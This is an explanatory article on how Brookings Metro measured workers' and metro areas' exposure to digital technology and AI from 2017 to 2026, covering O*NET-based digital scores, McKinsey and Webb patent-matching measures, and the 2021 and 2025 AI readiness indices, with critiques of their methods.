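# How Brookings Metro has measured workers' and places' exposure to AI, 2017 to 2026

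## What an exposure measure is, and the digital scores of 2017

Brookings Metro studies the economies of US cities and regions. It is part of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. In November 2017, when it was called the Metropolitan Policy Program, it published the first in a series of reports on which American workers and places would be most affected by digital technology and, later, artificial intelligence. Mark Muro, a senior fellow who works on technology and regional economies, led that report and the next one, published in January 2019.

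The reports rely on exposure measures, which give each occupation a score for how much a technology could affect the tasks its workers do, for better or worse. Paralegals with a high score might end up with less work, more work, or the same work done faster. The score does not show which of these will happen, so it is not a forecast of job loss. The scores came from workers' survey answers in 2017, from McKinsey's task ratings and Michael Webb's patent matching in 2019, and, starting in 2024, from OpenAI's task ratings.

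### O\*NET and the job as a bundle of tasks

The 2017 numbers come from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. Its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, first appeared in 1939 with short definitions of about 17,500 jobs, to help employment offices match job seekers to vacancies. O\*NET describes far fewer occupations in much more detail. According to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020), it provides 277 descriptors for each of almost 1,000 occupations, covering abilities, skills, knowledge, education, work activities, tasks and tools.

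The tasks matter most for the later reports. An O\*NET task statement describes one specific piece of work in a sentence, and *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counted 18,796 of them across 923 occupations. Workers say whether each task is relevant to their job and rate its importance. O\*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its importance averages 3 or more out of 5. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026) notes that researchers studying AI still use the database more than any other source for this purpose.

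These measures treat a job as a set of tasks, which technology changes piece by piece. Software that prepares invoices, for example, takes over only part of a bookkeeper's work. *Digitalization and the American workforce* (Muro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) draws on the best-known version of this argument, which the economist David Autor and several coauthors developed. In that version, computers replace people in routine tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive in tasks that require problem-solving or complex communication. The same technology can therefore reduce demand for one occupation and raise it for another, depending on the tasks each involves.

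### From occupations to places

Suppose every occupation has a score. To get from there to a city, most of the Brookings reports take an employment-weighted average, counting each occupation's score by its share of local jobs:

Aₚ = Σᵢ sᵢₚ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score of occupation i, and sᵢₚ is the share of jobs in place p that are in that occupation. The same sum can be used for an industry, or for women and men separately.

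An alternative is to pick a cut-off c and ask what percentage of workers have an occupation that scores above it. This is the threshold share:

Tₚ(c) = 100 × Σᵢ sᵢₚ × 1[xᵢ > c]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the occupation's score exceeds the cut-off and 0 when it doesn't.

The two formulas can give very different impressions of the same place. In a town where half the workers are in an occupation scoring 0.45 and half in one scoring 0.25, the average is 0.35, but the threshold share at a cut-off of 0.5 is zero. In a second town, where half the workers score 0.60 and half score 0.10, the average is again 0.35, but the threshold share is 50%. The second town is therefore more exposed than the first by threshold share, but equally exposed by average.

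Both formulas assume that an occupation's score is the same everywhere, since xᵢ has no subscript for place. A nurse in a rural clinic gets the same score as a nurse in a Boston research hospital. Two cities with the same mix of jobs therefore get the same score, however differently their employers work. Muro and colleagues had little choice, because O\*NET publishes averages for each occupation, not individual survey responses. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), which describes the survey's methods, explains that the estimates are meant to help users distinguish among occupations and may miss subtle differences between jobs in different industries.

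### How the 2017 score works

For the first report, Muro and colleagues measured how digital each occupation had become using two O\*NET variables: knowledge of computers and electronics, and the work activity "interacting with computers".

O\*NET rates such variables on two scales. Importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Level runs from 0 to 7 and measures how much of the skill the job requires. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important to both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers need a higher level of it. To make the scales comparable, O\*NET converts every rating to a range of 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible rating, dividing by the width of the scale and multiplying by 100. An importance rating of 3 becomes 50, and a level rating of 5 becomes 71.

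The digital score combines the four converted ratings. Soh, Oikonomou and colleagues (2022), in *Did the COVID-19 Recession Increase the Demand for Digital Occupations*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund that adopts the Brookings method, write it as:

Digital score = ( √(KL × KI) + √(WL × WI) ) / 2

KL and KI are the level and importance of computer knowledge, and WL and WI are the level and importance of working with computers. Each square root is a geometric mean, so a low rating on either scale lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If everyone in an occupation rates computer knowledge as unimportant, KI is zero and so is that half of the score. In the 2002 data, carpenters, roofers, dishwashers and crane operators scored 0.

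Muro and colleagues then sorted occupations into low, medium and high, with cut-offs at 33 and 60. They based the cut-offs on their judgment of what the underlying ratings meant, rather than on a mean or median. They decided that a high-digital occupation should rate at least 5 for level and 3 for importance on both variables, which the formula converts to √(71.4 × 50), or about 60. For medium, the minimum is a level of 3 and an importance of 2, which gives √(42.9 × 25), or about 33. An occupation that requires only modest technical knowledge can also reach 60 if it involves heavy computer use.

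The scores below, from Muro and colleagues, give a sense of the range.

| Occupation | Score, 2002 | Score, 2016 | Tier, 2016 | Mean annual wage, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, applications | 97 | 94 | High | $104,300 |
| Financial managers | 41 | 61 | High | $139,720 |
| Registered nurses | 38 | 55 | Medium | $72,180 |
| Office clerks, general | 53 | 55 | Medium | $33,010 |
| Security guards | 28 | 31 | Low | $29,730 |
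| Construction laborers | 2 | 17 | Low | $37,890 |
| Personal care aides | 16 | 14 | Low | $22,710 |

Muro and colleagues first matched O\*NET's 964 detailed occupations to the coarser classification that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for employment and wages, which left 774. To measure change over time, they then kept only those that O\*NET had first surveyed by 2004 and had updated at least once since 2009. The remaining 545 occupations still covered 90.8% of US employment in May 2016. Muro and colleagues treated each occupation's first survey as its 2002 score and its latest as its 2016 score, even where the latest dated from 2009. They call the resulting estimate of change conservative because they assume scores rose throughout the period.

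### What the scores showed

The average score rose from 29 in 2002 to 46 in 2016, and 517 of the 545 occupations became more digital. An endnote gives a different national mean, which rose from 25.9 to 40.8, and does not explain the difference. It attributes 14.6 of those 14.9 points to increased computer work within existing occupations, and almost none to people moving into digital occupations.

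Scores rose most in occupations that began in the low tier, from an average of 14 to 36. The average rose from 43 to 55 in occupations that began in the middle tier and fell by two points in those that began at the top. Tool and die makers went from 3 to 51. As occupations crossed the cut-offs between tiers, the high-digital share of employment rose from 4.8% to 23%, or about 32 million workers, and the low-digital share fell from 55.7% to 29.5%. Women averaged 48 and men 45, according to the web summary of Brookings' *Digitalization and the American workforce*. Women held about three-quarters of the jobs in many of the large medium-digital fields, such as health care and office administration, while men dominated the most digital fields and several of the least digital ones.

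Among large metropolitan areas, San Jose had the highest average score in 2016, at 47, and Las Vegas and Bakersfield had the lowest, at 36. The metros were converging by average score, since those that started lower tended to gain more, but Muro and colleagues found them diverging by the share of jobs in high-digital occupations, with the cut-off at 60. San Jose, Washington and Austin each had more than 10% of jobs in these occupations in 2002 and gained over 20 percentage points by 2016. Stockton, Youngstown and McAllen began below 2% and gained about 10 points.

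Both results can hold at once because a metro's average score can rise without its high-digital share rising. Welders went from 3 to 23 and truck drivers from 7 to 30, which raised the average in blue-collar metros a lot but moved none of these workers past 60. Accountants went from 48 to 63, so all of them crossed that threshold. The divergence also depends on measuring growth in percentage points. Stockton's high-digital share grew more than sevenfold, to 14.6%, while San Jose's grew less than fourfold, to about 38%, so Stockton was catching up in proportional terms.

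### Why a high score meant better pay

High-digital occupations paid an average of $72,896 in 2016, compared with $48,274 for medium-digital occupations and $30,393 for low-digital ones. Education could account for much of that gap, so Muro and colleagues ran a regression of each occupation's average wage on its digital score, controlling for the education level it typically required. In 2002, each additional point was associated with $166 more in annual pay, in 2016 dollars. By 2016, the figure was $293. At that rate, average pay in two occupations that both require a bachelor's degree but score 20 points apart would differ by nearly $5,900 a year.

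This is a correlation among occupations, and it doesn't show that teaching someone spreadsheets would raise their pay by that amount. The evidence for cities is even weaker. Metros with higher average scores had higher wages, but once Muro and colleagues controlled for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, the digital score was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that, at the metro level, the score largely reflects educational attainment. In the report's main text, they still suggest that local digital skills may be contributing to the widening gap between cities, a claim that regression doesn't support.

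Occupations with high digital scores also appeared safer from automation. By McKinsey's estimates, machines could take over around 30% of their task content, compared with nearly 60% in occupations with low scores.

The survey questions explain why this is so, though it may seem backwards to readers of later AI measures, who tend to take a high score as a warning. O\*NET asked people who held a job how much they needed to know about computers and how central computers were to their work. An occupation scored high because its workers already used computers, and the score included no estimate of what a machine could do in their place. The survey also left out people who had lost their jobs to software. In Autor's terms, computers complemented the work of most people in high-scoring occupations.

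That is only mostly true, though. Office clerks scored 55, the same as nurses, even though much clerical work is the rule-following kind that Autor expects computers to absorb. A single score for computer use doesn't distinguish a nurse who consults a screen from a clerk whose whole job may be done on one. Between 2010 and 2016, jobs grew quickly in computing and business occupations, at the top of the digital scale, and in personal care and food preparation, near the bottom. They grew much more slowly in the middle, in office administration and education.

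### Limits of the survey

Muro and colleagues call the uniform national scores a key shortcoming because they could make every local and industry figure inaccurate. If employers in San Jose expect more computer skill from their clerks than employers in Bakersfield do, the published figures understate the gap between the two places.

They also concede that some of O\*NET's information came from much earlier surveys, so actual requirements in 2017 may have been higher than the scores implied. Soh and colleagues say that O\*NET updates the computer-related items for roughly 100 of 900 occupations a year, which was too slow for them to detect any change in skills during the pandemic. Mushkudiani, Vuik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Digital score for occupations*, a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, that survey-based indicators often lack detail about the variety of tasks and reflect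 the biases of people describing their own work. They built their Dutch score from expert-compiled lists of the skills each occupation needs.

The choice of occupations also mattered. Brookings' later update, *As the digitalization of work expands, place-based solutions can bridge the gaps*, used further O\*NET releases to score 761 occupations covering 98% of the workforce. The average score reached 48 in 2020, and the high-digital share reached 26%. But the update also puts the high-digital share in 2002 at 9%, nearly double the original 4.8%, and according to a footnote, its figures may not be exactly consistent with those of 2017. The share of highly digital jobs grew almost fivefold in 14 years on the original figures, and about threefold in 18 years on the updated ones.

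## 2019: McKinsey's task ratings and Webb's patent matching

In 2019 Brookings went from measuring how much workers use computers to measuring how much of their work a machine could do. In January, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) found in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* that low-paid workers without degrees had the most automatable jobs. In November they used a measure of AI alone and found that better-paid workers with degrees were generally the most exposed.

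### How McKinsey rated tasks

The January scores came from a 2017 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company. According to *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a McKinsey presentation of the study, analysts split about 800 occupations into 2,000 distinct work activities, such as greeting customers in a shop, and listed the capabilities each activity requires. Some are physical, like fine motor skills and navigation, and others are social, like sensing what another person feels. The analysts then judged whether already demonstrated technology could supply those capabilities.

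An occupation's automation potential is the share of its current task content that such technology could in principle take over. Packaging machine operators scored 100%, retail salespeople 47% and management analysts 4%.

Muro and colleagues averaged these ratings for industries, states, metro areas and counties, weighting them by employment figures from Emsi, a labor-market data company. As in 2017, each occupation had a single national score, so local averages differed only because the mix of jobs did.

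### The January findings

The national average automation potential was 46%. Muro and colleagues called an occupation's potential "high" above 70% and "low" below 30%. A quarter of US jobs, about 36 million, were in the high tier, 36% were in the middle, and 39% were in the low tier. Occupations above 90% accounted for only 4% of employment, and those at 100% for about half of one percent.

Food preparation averaged 81%, factory production 79% and office support 60%, while business and financial occupations averaged 14%. Occupations that typically require less than a bachelor's degree averaged 55%, and those that require one averaged 24%. The gap was smaller by workers' own education, with averages of 49% for those without a degree and 29% for those with one.

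Among the 100 largest metro areas, Toledo ranked highest at 50%, followed by Greensboro-High Point at 49%. San Jose was at 40% and Washington, D.C. at 39%. Muro and colleagues describe education as decisive for large metros, but their own figures include exceptions. In both Bakersfield and Seattle, 23.2% of jobs were above the 70% cut-off, although 16.3% of adults in Bakersfield had a bachelor's degree, the lowest share of the 100, compared with 42% in Seattle.

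Men averaged 43% and women 40%, mostly because men hold most of the jobs in production, transportation and construction. Workers aged 16 to 24 averaged 49%, compared with 40% for those aged 25 to 54. The younger group made up about 9% of the workforce but 29% of workers in food preparation and serving. Hispanic workers averaged 47%, Black workers 44%, white workers 40% and Asian workers 39%.

The figures for men and women are both below the national average of 46% because Muro and colleagues took the demographic figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and the national figure from a different mix of employment data. The demographic groups can be compared with each other, but not with the national average.

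Muro and colleagues acknowledged that the scores predict little. The ratings cover tasks that already exist and leave out any new work that technology creates. They also describe what is technically possible, so Muro and colleagues ask readers to treat them as an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one". McKinsey expected full adoption no earlier than 2065.

The 70% cut-off is even weaker. Muro and colleagues call it "mostly arbitrary" and report that several statistical tests pointed to a threshold between 75% and 85%. They kept 70% because other studies used it, and they mention in an endnote that a further check found a natural break in the data just above that level. Delivery drivers, at 78%, are high-risk with a cut-off of 70% but medium-risk with one of 80%. Raising the cut-off to 90% would shrink the headline share of high-risk jobs from a quarter to 4%.

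### How Webb matched patents to tasks

McKinsey's approach depends on experts knowing what a technology can do. That is reasonable for industrial robots, which have been around for decades, but about half of all AI patents in 2019 were less than five years old. *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim 2019) therefore used a method that Michael Webb, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, had developed to avoid asking experts. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb 2019) measured how much the text of patents overlaps with the text of job descriptions. Applicants pay to file patents, so patents give some indication of which uses people expect to be commercially valuable.

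The method has six steps:

1. Webb collected 16,400 AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network".
2. A program extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from the patent titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases", for example, gives the pair "diagnose disease". Webb then counted how often each pair occurred.
3. He extracted pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions in the same way. "Interpret tests to diagnose patients' condition" gives "interpret test" and "diagnose condition".
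4. He matched the two sets of pairs. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, he used a hierarchy of noun meanings, so that a task could match a patent with a similar object as well as an identical one. Tasks whose pairs are common in AI patents score higher.
5. He averaged the task scores within each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that workers do often and that are important and relevant to the job.
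6. He standardized the results by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The last step, standardizing the scores, makes them easy to misread. The raw score is the average percentage of AI-patent pairs that appear in an occupation's tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives its range as 0 to 1.49, its mean as 0.42 and its standard deviation as 0.29. A raw score of 1.00 becomes (1.00 − 0.42) / 0.29, or 2.0, and an occupation with no matches gets about −1.4. A standardized score of zero means average exposure. A Webb score of 2.0 only ranks an occupation relative to others, whereas McKinsey's 47% for retail salespeople is an estimate of how much of the job machines could do.

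Like any exposure score, Webb's doesn't show whether AI would help or replace the worker. Webb was pessimistic, though, because the November 2019 version of his paper found that employment and wages later fell in occupations highly exposed to earlier software and industrial robots.

### The November findings

Of the 769 occupations Webb analyzed, 740 had at least one match with an AI patent, a low threshold, since one matching pair in one task is enough. Muro and colleagues put 18% of jobs, about 25 million, in the high-exposure tier, 34% in the middle tier and 48% in the low tier. They concluded that the coming disruption looked "relatively confined".

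The tiers can't support that conclusion, because the method used to set them fixes roughly how many occupations count as highly exposed, whatever Webb's scores are. Those scores have no natural equivalent of "70% of tasks", so Muro and colleagues found the percentiles at which McKinsey's 30% and 70% fell in the ranking of occupations, and used the same percentiles in Webb's ranking. This put the cutoffs at scores of −0.22 and 0.78. The high tier fell from 25% of jobs in the January report to 18% in the November report because the occupations at the top of Webb's list employ fewer people than those at the top of McKinsey's.

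Workers with a bachelor's degree had an average exposure score of 0.21 and those with a graduate degree 0.15, while no group with less education averaged above 0.04. Exposure rose with an occupation's pay up to about the 90th percentile and then dipped. Men averaged 0.22 and women −0.06. Workers aged 25 to 54 now scored higher than younger workers, and Asian and white workers scored higher than Hispanic and Black workers.

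San Jose came first among the 100 largest metros, at 0.20. Las Vegas was 98th, at −0.16, and McAllen, Texas was last, at −0.24. Most of the places in between are hard to tell apart because 76 of the 100 scored within 0.05 standard deviations of zero. Muro and colleagues write that big, technology-focused metros were among the most exposed. That is true of San Jose and Seattle, but Austin ranked 72nd and New York 81st, both below average.

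### How complete the reversal was

The table compares the two measures for some of the broad occupational groups that Muro and colleagues used in both reports.

| Occupational group | Automation potential, January | Standardized AI exposure, November |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 |
| Production | 79% | 0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 56% | 1.48 |
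| Computer and mathematical | 37% | 1.04 |
| Life, physical and social science | 32% | 1.19 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 0.86 |
| Education, training and library | 18% | −0.37 |
| Business and financial operations | 14% | 0.64 |

Food service went from the most exposed group to the least, which explains most of the change in Las Vegas's exposure. Engineers and financial staff rose in the ranking. The November report's subtitle, "Better-paid, better-educated workers face the most exposure," reflects these changes.

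Factory work, however, scored high on both measures, and so did the places that depend on it. Greensboro-High Point had the second-highest automation potential of the large metros named in January and ranked ninth for AI exposure in November. Toledo fell to 32nd, still slightly above average. Indiana and Kentucky were the top two states both times. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that much of the state map was familiar, and name Nevada and Washington state as the exceptions. Men were more exposed than women in both reports, by a clearer margin in the second.

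Farming is the strongest counterexample to the subtitle. It had the highest AI exposure of all 22 groups, although its workers earned an average of $27,800 and seldom needed a degree. It barely affects the national pattern because the employment data include only about 424,000 jobs in the whole agricultural sector, out of 142.5 million. But it can matter a great deal locally. Muro and colleagues list the Californian farming centers of Salinas and Madera among the most exposed metros of any size.

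They attribute the reversal to the two reports measuring different technologies. McKinsey's ratings mixed robotics, software and AI. Experts knew robotics and software much better than AI, so the ratings mostly reflected how machines take over routine and predictable work. AI, in their view, is suited to prediction and pattern-finding, which analysts and engineers do more of than cooks.

Webb's other results support this. He used the same matching method for robot and software patents and found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. Since the method was the same, the differences must come from the patents.

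But between January and November Brookings changed its method as well as the technology it studied, and the method also affects the results. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) also matched patents to tasks, but it used a different algorithm and selected patents differently, and its scores had no correlation with Webb's AI scores. Its main score covers a much wider range of technologies, so one wouldn't expect close agreement, but even its narrower scores for AI-related technologies were not strongly correlated with Webb's. Some of the November report's apparent findings about AI may therefore be due to how Webb matched words.

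### Testing the word matching on individual jobs

*How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, a short Brookings article on the method, credits Webb's approach with showing "in precise, objective terms" what AI can do. The approach is objective in that it uses no expert ratings. Comparing similar jobs makes it easier to judge whether it is precise.

Computer programmers scored 1.96, among the highest of the examples Muro and colleagues published, while web developers scored −0.07, slightly below car mechanics and plumbers. Both jobs involve writing code, so an AI capability that transformed one would probably affect the other. The gap more likely arose because O\*NET describes their tasks in different words, and the words used for programmers are more common in patent titles. McKinsey's ratings had a similar problem, with 38% for computer programmers and 8% for people who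 develop software applications.

Office and administrative support is a bigger concern because it employs so many people. Its average score of −0.34 is well below construction's. Yet in the report's closing discussion, Muro and colleagues list office and phone workers, transcribers and customer service workers among those AI was already replacing. They don't mention that this conflicts with their scores.

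Other researchers have found that Webb's method overrates AI's effect on some work and underrates it on other work. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) points out that the method rated elevator installers among the occupations most affected by AI. When the researchers used deep learning to compare whole texts, only 1 of the installers' 20 tasks appeared affected. The paper also lists tasks for which Webb found no patent, and suggests that his method discards some verb-noun pairs and misses details that appear only in a patent's abstract. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but their objection is reasonable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise notes that verb-noun pairs can lose the context that gives them meaning.

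Farming may illustrate the problem. O\*NET lists using geospatial technology to plan soil sampling as a task for agricultural technicians, and the pairs extracted from it include "identify site" and "test characteristic". Phrases that general could match patents unrelated to soil. The farming score could still be right, since precision agriculture does use AI, but this is a reason to check the underlying matches before relying on it.

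### What generative AI did and didn't overturn

Orrell (2025) gets this history wrong in *AI and American Dynamism*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. The article describes the January 2019 report as a forecast based on computer and automation trends from 1980 to 2016. According to Orrell, Brookings expected a repeat of the shock that had hit the Midwest and South, and then generative AI, which produces text, images and code, overturned Brookings's assumptions.

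The January report also analyzes how jobs and wages changed from 1980 to 2016. Muro and colleagues used work by Autor and his fellow economist David Dorn to classify occupations as routine, manual or abstract. They found that employment had grown mainly at the top and bottom of the pay scale while routine jobs in the middle declined. They based their forecast on McKinsey's ratings of what demonstrated technology could do, rather than extending these trends.

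The results also differ. Low-paid service jobs had largely escaped automation before 2016, and many displaced factory and clerical workers ended up in them, but those jobs were the most exposed in the forecast. New York, San Francisco and Washington had high concentrations of routine office work in 1980, but New York and Washington were among the large metros with the lowest automation potential in 2016. Orrell's reading is understandable, because Muro and colleagues stress the continuity and write that their analysis "projects more of the same". They meant that the two analyses pointed in a similar direction, especially for manufacturing regions.

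In its January report, the Brookings team warned that AI might put pressure on higher-wage, non-routine jobs, and an endnote cited an unpublished 2018 manuscript by Webb as evidence. By November, three years before the release of ChatGPT, the team's main finding was that AI would reach well-paid office workers. Orrell is right that estimates of AI's effects go out of date quickly, but the first revision came from a new way of measuring exposure, when the technology itself had hardly changed.

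## 2021 and 2025: indices of metro areas' readiness for AI

In 2021 and 2025, Brookings studied where people research, build and adopt AI, rather than whose tasks AI could do. The 2019 reports scored occupations and averaged the scores over each place's mix of jobs. To help local leaders plan economic development, the 2021 and 2025 reports mostly counted things in each place, such as patents, university grants and job postings. In 2025, Brookings called what it was measuring "readiness".

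Webb's method and readiness indices use patents differently. If a company in San Jose patents software that inspects crops, Webb's method uses the patent's wording to raise the measured exposure of farm workers everywhere, including in places with no AI industry. A readiness index counts the same patent only for San Jose, where the company is.

### The seven indicators of 2021

Muro and Liu (2021), in *The geography of AI*, compared 384 metro areas on four indicators of research and three of commercialization.

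| Indicator | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants to universities for AI projects | Research | STAR METRICS, a federal database |
| Federal AI contracts with private firms | Research | Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI |
| Papers at leading AI conferences | Research | NeurIPS and ICML proceedings |
| AI patents | Research | US Patent and Trademark Office |
| Companies selling AI products | Commercialization | Crunchbase, a startup database |
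| Job postings asking for AI skills | Commercialization | Emsi |
| Online résumés listing AI skills | Commercialization | Emsi |

They divided each count by population, so ten AI companies in a metro of 100,000 people count as much as 1,000 in a metro of 10 million. Otherwise the biggest cities would lead on most indicators on size alone.

They then sorted the metros with k-means clustering, which groups places with similar profiles. Each metro is a point with seven coordinates, one per indicator. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centers. It assigns every metro to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its metros, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

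The algorithm doesn't choose k. Muro and Liu tried every value from 3 to 9, clustered the research and commercialization indicators separately, and kept the grouping they found most useful. They don't say whether they put the indicators on a common scale first, which would affect which metros count as near each other. They settled on five groups:

- **Superstars (2):** San Francisco and San Jose.
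- **Early adopters (13):** metros with above-average activity, including New York, Boston, Seattle and Austin.
- **Research and contracting centers (21):** mostly university towns that win federal money but have little commercial AI, such as Ames, Iowa. Madison and Pittsburgh are larger examples.
- **Potential adoption centers (87):** metros with some activity, at below-average rates. Chicago, Dallas and Houston are here.
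- **Others (261):** metros with no significant AI activity.

Dividing by population put Santa Fe and Lincoln, Nebraska, in the same group as New York and two groups above Chicago. Muro and Liu name only two top AI employers in Lincoln, American Express and the University of Nebraska. In a metro that small, one or two employers can greatly affect the result.

The Bay Area had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Per person, it had around four times as many AI companies and job postings as the average early adopter. Muro and Liu write that the superstars and early adopters together held about two-thirds of the nation's AI assets. That can't be true of federal grants, because the 87 potential adoption centers received 37% of them and the research centers received some of the rest.

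### The fourteen measures of 2025

Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by Muro and Shriya Methkupally, expanded the index to 14 measures under three "pillars": talent, innovation and adoption. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* lists the Dallas values for 13 of them and separately gives the share of firms using AI, which is probably the fourteenth.

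| Pillar | Measure | Dallas-Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Graduates in computing, engineering and mathematics | 530,550 |
| Talent | Ph.D. students in related programs | 2,093 |
| Talent | Workers listing AI skills online | 7,838 |
| Innovation | Papers at top AI conferences | 49 |
| Innovation | AI patents | 816 |
| Innovation | Federal AI research contracts | 5 |
| Innovation | Federal credits for high-performance computing | 9.9 million |
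| Adoption | Job postings asking for AI skills | 22,043 |
| Adoption | AI startups | 344 |
| Adoption | Venture capital deals for AI companies | 137 |
| Adoption | Jobs exposed to generative AI | 36% |
| Adoption | Firms keeping files in digital form | 31% |
| Adoption | Firms using cloud technology | 26% |
| Adoption | Firms using AI | About 5% |

The published metro profiles put each measure on a scale from 0 for the worst metro to 1 for the best. Suppose 40% of firms used cloud technology in the top metro and 10% in the bottom one. Dallas's 26% would then score (26 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.53. If the top metro's share rose to 50%, Dallas's score would drop to 0.40 even if its own share stayed the same.

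Brookings also had to decide how much each of the 14 measures should count when combining them into three pillars. The method is in the full report rather than the web summary, but the weights can change which metro ranks higher. For example, a hypothetical metro A might score 0.8 on job postings and 0.2 on cloud use, while metro B scores 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, A leads by 0.50 to 0.45, but if cloud use counts double, B leads by 0.47 to 0.40. Dallas ranked 13th overall and Philadelphia 14th of 195, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and a modest change in weights could plausibly swap metros ranked this closely.

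### How the tiers work

Brookings sorted 195 larger metros into six tiers and treated another 192 smaller ones separately.

| Tier | Metros | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | San Francisco and San Jose, dominant on all three pillars |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
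| Others | 43 | Behind on several |

"Strong" appears to mean being in the top quarter of metros on a pillar. Dallas Innovates gives that as the standard for Star Hubs, and the tier sizes fit it exactly. A quarter of the 195 metros is about 49, so the three pillars have 147 top-quarter places in total. The 30 Superstars and Star Hubs would fill three places each (90), the 14 Emerging Centers two each (28) and the 29 Focused Movers one each (29), which also adds up to 147. Brookings describes its method as a cluster analysis, as in 2021, but counting each metro's top-quarter pillars and setting the Bay Area apart would give the same tier sizes.

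If so, a metro can enter the top quarter of a pillar only if another drops out, and at most 49 metros could be Superstars or Star Hubs, however much AI activity the country had.

The Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce's *Metro Metrics August 2026* (2026) puts Madison, for example, in the top quarter for talent and innovation but in the middle half for adoption, which makes it an Emerging Center. Since the Brookings analysis, the number of Madison residents with degrees in computing, mathematics or engineering has grown by 17%, from 29,229 to 34,311. This growth can't lift Madison to a higher tier, because it was already in the top quarter for talent. The Chamber concludes that Madison needs more adoption to become a Star Hub, but adoption would have to grow faster there than in the metros just above it. Nationally, the share of firms using AI rose from 4% in early 2023 to 8.7% in mid-2025,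 so adoption has been rising in competing metros too.

At the top, the Bay Area had 13% of AI job postings and 2.7% of metropolitan employment. Together, the Bay Area and the 28 Star Hubs had 67% of the postings.

### What the counts leave out

Both indices use easily collected records as stand-ins for AI activity. Counts of AI job postings, for example, depend heavily on the definition used. Muro and Liu cite Burning Glass, a labor-market data company, which counted about 160,000 AI postings in 2019. Their own index used Emsi's data, in which the potential adoption centers alone had 154,054 postings, or 36% of the total. That implies about 428,000 postings nationally, more than two and a half times the Burning Glass figure for the same year. Muro and Liu counted a posting if it mentioned at least one skill on their list, so a longer or shorter list would have given a different number.

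The way Muro and Liu assigned locations in 2021 is another problem. They assigned patents to the owner's location, because they wanted to know where the patents were available for commercial use, and companies' conference papers to headquarters. A paper by a Google researcher in New York would count for San Jose, which probably makes research look more concentrated in the Bay Area than it is.

The adoption pillar of the 2025 index combines different kinds of measures. Startups and venture capital deals show where people build AI products, while cloud use and digital files only suggest that a firm could adopt AI easily. The share of firms using AI is the most direct measure of adoption. In Dallas it was only about 5%, which Brookings considered typical even of top metros. Metros in a low tier don't necessarily use little AI, since Brookings found "notable adoption activity" among the Nascent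 Adopters, which lag mainly on talent and innovation.

Newer data also suggest that the metro areas building AI aren't always the ones using it most. *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it* (Wink, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures in which Denver, Phoenix and Washington lead in business use of AI. In 2021, Brookings classed Washington as an early adopter but Denver as only a potential adoption center.

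### Why a higher tier in 2025 doesn't mean growth

Dallas was in the fourth of five groups in 2021 and the second of six tiers in 2025. Dallas Innovates treats this as evidence that the region's AI footprint had expanded. It also writes that the region's cloud readiness and exposure to generative AI "surged", but the 2021 index measured neither.

Brookings changed the index between 2021 and 2025. It doubled the number of measures, replaced the 2021 groups with tiers based on three pillars, and ranked only the larger metros against each other. Dallas's change of tier therefore can't show whether its AI industry grew, though it may well have. Chicago and Columbus made the same jump. Measuring growth would require following one indicator, defined the same way, over time.

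It is easy to make the same mistake with the national figures. The Bay Area's share of a quarter in 2021 refers to papers, patents and companies, while its 13% in 2025 refers to job postings, so the two figures don't show a decline. The shares of postings aren't directly comparable either, because the top groups contain different metros. The 36 metros in the top three groups of 2021 had at most 64% of postings, and the top 30 of 2025 had 67%. That difference doesn't by itself show growing concentration, since the later group includes Dallas and Chicago in place of Lincoln and Ames.

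Brookings doesn't appear to have updated the index in 2026. The Madison chamber was still using the 2025 tiers in August of that year.

### Where readiness and exposure part ways

San Jose topped Webb's list of large metros for AI exposure and was a Superstar in both readiness reports. Bakersfield ranked second on that list but wasn't among the 36 metros in the top three readiness groups of 2021. Farming probably explains much of Bakersfield's exposure, since farm work can overlap heavily with AI patents even in a place that produces few patents of its own.

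Austin and New York differ in the opposite direction. They were early adopters in 2021 and Star Hubs in 2025, but they scored below average on Webb's measure of exposure. Both had many people building AI, but many more in jobs that Webb's method rated as less exposed.

The 2025 index includes exposure as one of its measures of readiness, which makes the two harder to separate. For example, the 36% of Dallas jobs exposed to generative AI counts toward the metro's adoption score. Other things being equal, a metro with more exposed workers therefore scores as more ready. Any correlation between the 2025 tiers and the exposure scores that Brookings has based on OpenAI's task ratings since 2024 is partly a result of how the index is constructed.

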